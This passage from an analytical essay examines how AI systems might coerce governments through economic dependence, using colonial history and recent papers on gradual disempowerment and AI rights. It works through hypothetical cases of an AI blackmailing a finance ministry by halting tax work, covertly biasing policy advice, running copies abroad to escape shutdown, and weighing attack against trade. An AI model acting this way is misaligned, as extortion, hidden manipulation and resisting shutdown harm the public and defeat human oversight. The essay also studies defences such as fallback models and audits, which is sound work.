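An AI system's owner would also usually side with the customer. United Fruit could ask Washington for help against Guatemala, but a company whose AI was blackmailing a finance ministry would want the system stopped as much as the ministry did, because its other customers would be watching.

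### What each side would lose, and how governments could escape

An AI system that stops working also stops earning the money that pays for its electricity and chips, which people own. People would lose a service, perhaps a vital one, while the system could lose its means of pursuing any aim. By Hirschman's reasoning, this makes the AI the more dependent party.

That could change if the AI expected its owner to shut it down anyway, because it would then have little to lose by striking. It could also change if AI systems had resources of their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving them permanent legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the compute they need to exist. This security is meant to protect AIs from people and from each other, so that none would need to seek dominance. The proposal would also forbid the simplest response to a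 strike, which is to cut the power.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to this worry by arguing that human rights often conflict, and that the principles courts use to settle those conflicts could also apply to shutdowns. But a hearing takes time, and a tax office or hospital might not be able to wait long.

If the AI did have the stronger position, governments could try to switch systems. Suppose a country divides its AI spending equally among four suppliers. In the loss formula with σ = 5, losing one supplier reduces the usefulness of its AI by 7%, but losing three at once reduces it by 29%. Three suppliers that all build on the same model could easily stop together, so a country with four suppliers may have only two independent ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may spread in this way where essential institutions share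 models or infrastructure.

Seizing the data centre could work better against a misaligned AI than against a foreign company, because chip makers and their governments would probably rather help stop the AI than cut off supplies. Officials could also run an open-weight model on the same machines.

Oil-producing countries succeeded in the 1970s partly because so many of them acted together, and governments facing the same AI could act together too. Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* reports that many leaders feel they have lost control of their digital infrastructure and that an alliance of mid-sized countries appeals to them, though their complaint is about American policy. Its leading example of the new cooperation is a trade agreement between the European Union and India, which had languished for 17 years. Governments would have to move faster than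 that against an AI, though they might do so in an emergency.

### What a threat could obtain

In 1916 the United States withheld the Dominican Republic's customs revenue, but the Dominican government still refused its terms, so the United States imposed military rule. An AI system that cut off a country's revenue could meet the same refusal, and it would have no troops to impose its terms.

The successes were mostly narrower. At Suez, American financial pressure secured a single act, and the patrons in the wars Elias studied got full compliance with only about a third of their requests. Broad and lasting obedience, such as Britain had in Egypt after 1882, was accompanied by a military garrison.

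An AI might also want much more than Britain did. Britain wanted Argentina to trade, repay its loans and treat British companies well, and Argentine ranchers wanted much the same. If an AI wanted most of a country's electricity or land, hardly anyone there would willingly give it up.

An AI would also have advantages that no empire had. Anglo-Iranian could not take its refinery out of the country when Iran nationalised the oil industry, whereas a copy of a model can keep running abroad. An AI also might not look like a foreign ruler. Egyptian officers could attack Egypt's British finance minister in the street, but taxpayers who disliked an AI's tax assessment would probably blame their own ministry, because its name would be on the letter.

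The most important difference may be that AI could do the work of local collaborators. The collaborators Robinson described limited what foreigners could demand because they had to satisfy their own followers. Software that assesses taxes and drafts decrees has no followers, but it also lacks the authority that made local collaborators useful, so a minister would still have to sign the decrees and could refuse.

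### A finance ministry after ten years

Suppose a country collects €100 billion a year in taxes and has 6,000 officials to assess them. Its tax ministry hands the work to an AI system, which calculates what people owe, chooses whom to audit and updates the software when the law changes. The ministry stops hiring assessors, and 8% of those remaining leave each year. After ten years about 2,600 are left, and few of them have assessed a tax return since the change.

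Then the system stops work and demands that the government drop a planned limit on electricity for data centres. Suppose this interrupts only 40% of revenue, because employers and shops can still pay some taxes using their own calculations. The ministry's losses depend on what it can use in place of the system.

| Fallback | Time to restore collection | Revenue lost or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | €40 billion |
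| Recalled staff and simpler rules | 6 months | €20 billion |
| A stored open-weight model that staff test every year | 2 weeks | €1.5 billion |

These numbers are invented, and much of the money would only be late, since taxpayers would still owe it. But they illustrate how the bargain would work. If dropping the electricity limit cost €10 billion, a ministry with no fallback would lose less by giving in, while one with a tested replacement would lose less by refusing. Even the unprepared ministry should refuse if it expected a similar demand every year, because giving in five times would cost more than the longest strike. The threat would therefore work better for winning a single concession than for running the country.

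The result also depends on who holds the money. If taxpayers pay into an account that officials control, the ministry can ask everyone to pay what they paid last year while it repairs the system. If the AI controlled the accounts as well, the ministry would be closer to the position of the Beijing government after 1911, when the customs service began to hold the money it collected.

An AI system could probably gain more influence by giving biased advice than by withholding its work. For example, it could overstate how much a tax on data centres would damage the economy, and ministers would drop the tax believing the decision was their own. The working test applied to Argentina would miss this, because the government never tries to refuse anything. Having people reassess a random 1% of five million tax returns, at two hours each, would take about 60 full-time staff, who would also maintain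 the skill of assessing returns. This would catch biased assessments but not biased forecasts, which nobody can check until years later.

### Losing influence without a power-seeking AI

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60% of American output goes to workers. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for educated citizens helped move South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy.

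If AI did this work more cheaply, companies and governments that kept using people would fall behind those that switched. Each decision to switch could make sense on its own, and the AI could do what its owner asked. But a government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil income. Elections could continue but matter less, and people might be richer for a time. Redistributing the profits would help people financially, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

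This resembles Argentina before 1914, where no foreign official had to give orders because the groups in power gained from foreign trade. It makes the first of the five premises more important and doesn't need the ones about threats. It is also just as hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the share of American output paid to workers has been stable for over a century, so their case depends on AI being different from earlier machines. They propose measuring AI's share of output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

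In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in accounts like this one society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike. Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect AI to do, so a backlash could change its course long before the technology matured. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each produce a different result from the American one.

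Jedlička is right that the gradual story gives resistance too small a role. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it, but mostly to say that AI-run surveillance and policing could suppress it. On divergence, they answer that countries that held back might end up poorer and weaker than those that did not. The English machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and investors who defend the industry politically because their incomes depend on it. They would be collaborators in Robinson's sense, and an AI system that nobody had reason to defend would be much easier to switch off.

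Jedlička offers historical parallels rather than a forecast. He concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The longer that took, the fewer people would remember how to do the work.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Dependence can also give both sides a reason not to fight. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think that people and misaligned AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can.

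They explain the effect with a simple sale. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one side cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. So neither side keeps the bargain. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, and both sides keep the bargain. Many such sales would make peace worth more than an attack. People might, for example, pay an AI in computing time for a cancer treatment.

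Whether an AI would do better to trade with people or attack them depends on the total value of future trade. Suppose an attack would gain the AI 100 once, trade gains it 10 a year, and it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200, so peace is the better choice. If people contribute less and the AI's gains from trade fall to 4 a year, trade is worth only 80 and attacking becomes the better choice.

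Salib and Goldstein expect people to have useful work to offer for longer than many assume. Even an AI that did every job better would gain by leaving some jobs to people, if its own time were worth more elsewhere. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but the wage may be too low to live on. If the computing time a job needs could earn $50 elsewhere, a person can charge up to $50 for doing the job. If chips become so plentiful that the same time is worth $1, the person can charge at most $1. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by then AIs might be outbidding people for land and energy.

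*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that more trade makes conflict between countries less likely and less intense, though cause and effect are hard to separate. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* notes that Norman Angell thought economic ties had made war between great powers too costly shortly before the First World War. This evidence also comes from countries, which have armies, borders and populations of roughly similar abilities, so it may not apply to AIs.

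Even if trade keeps the peace, one side can use it to control the other when the other depends on it far more, as Bulgaria did in the 1930s. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. But that property would also let it hold out longer in a dispute. Whether the AI's rights made people safer would depend partly on how much it owned, and on whether the finance ministry had kept its 60 assessors.
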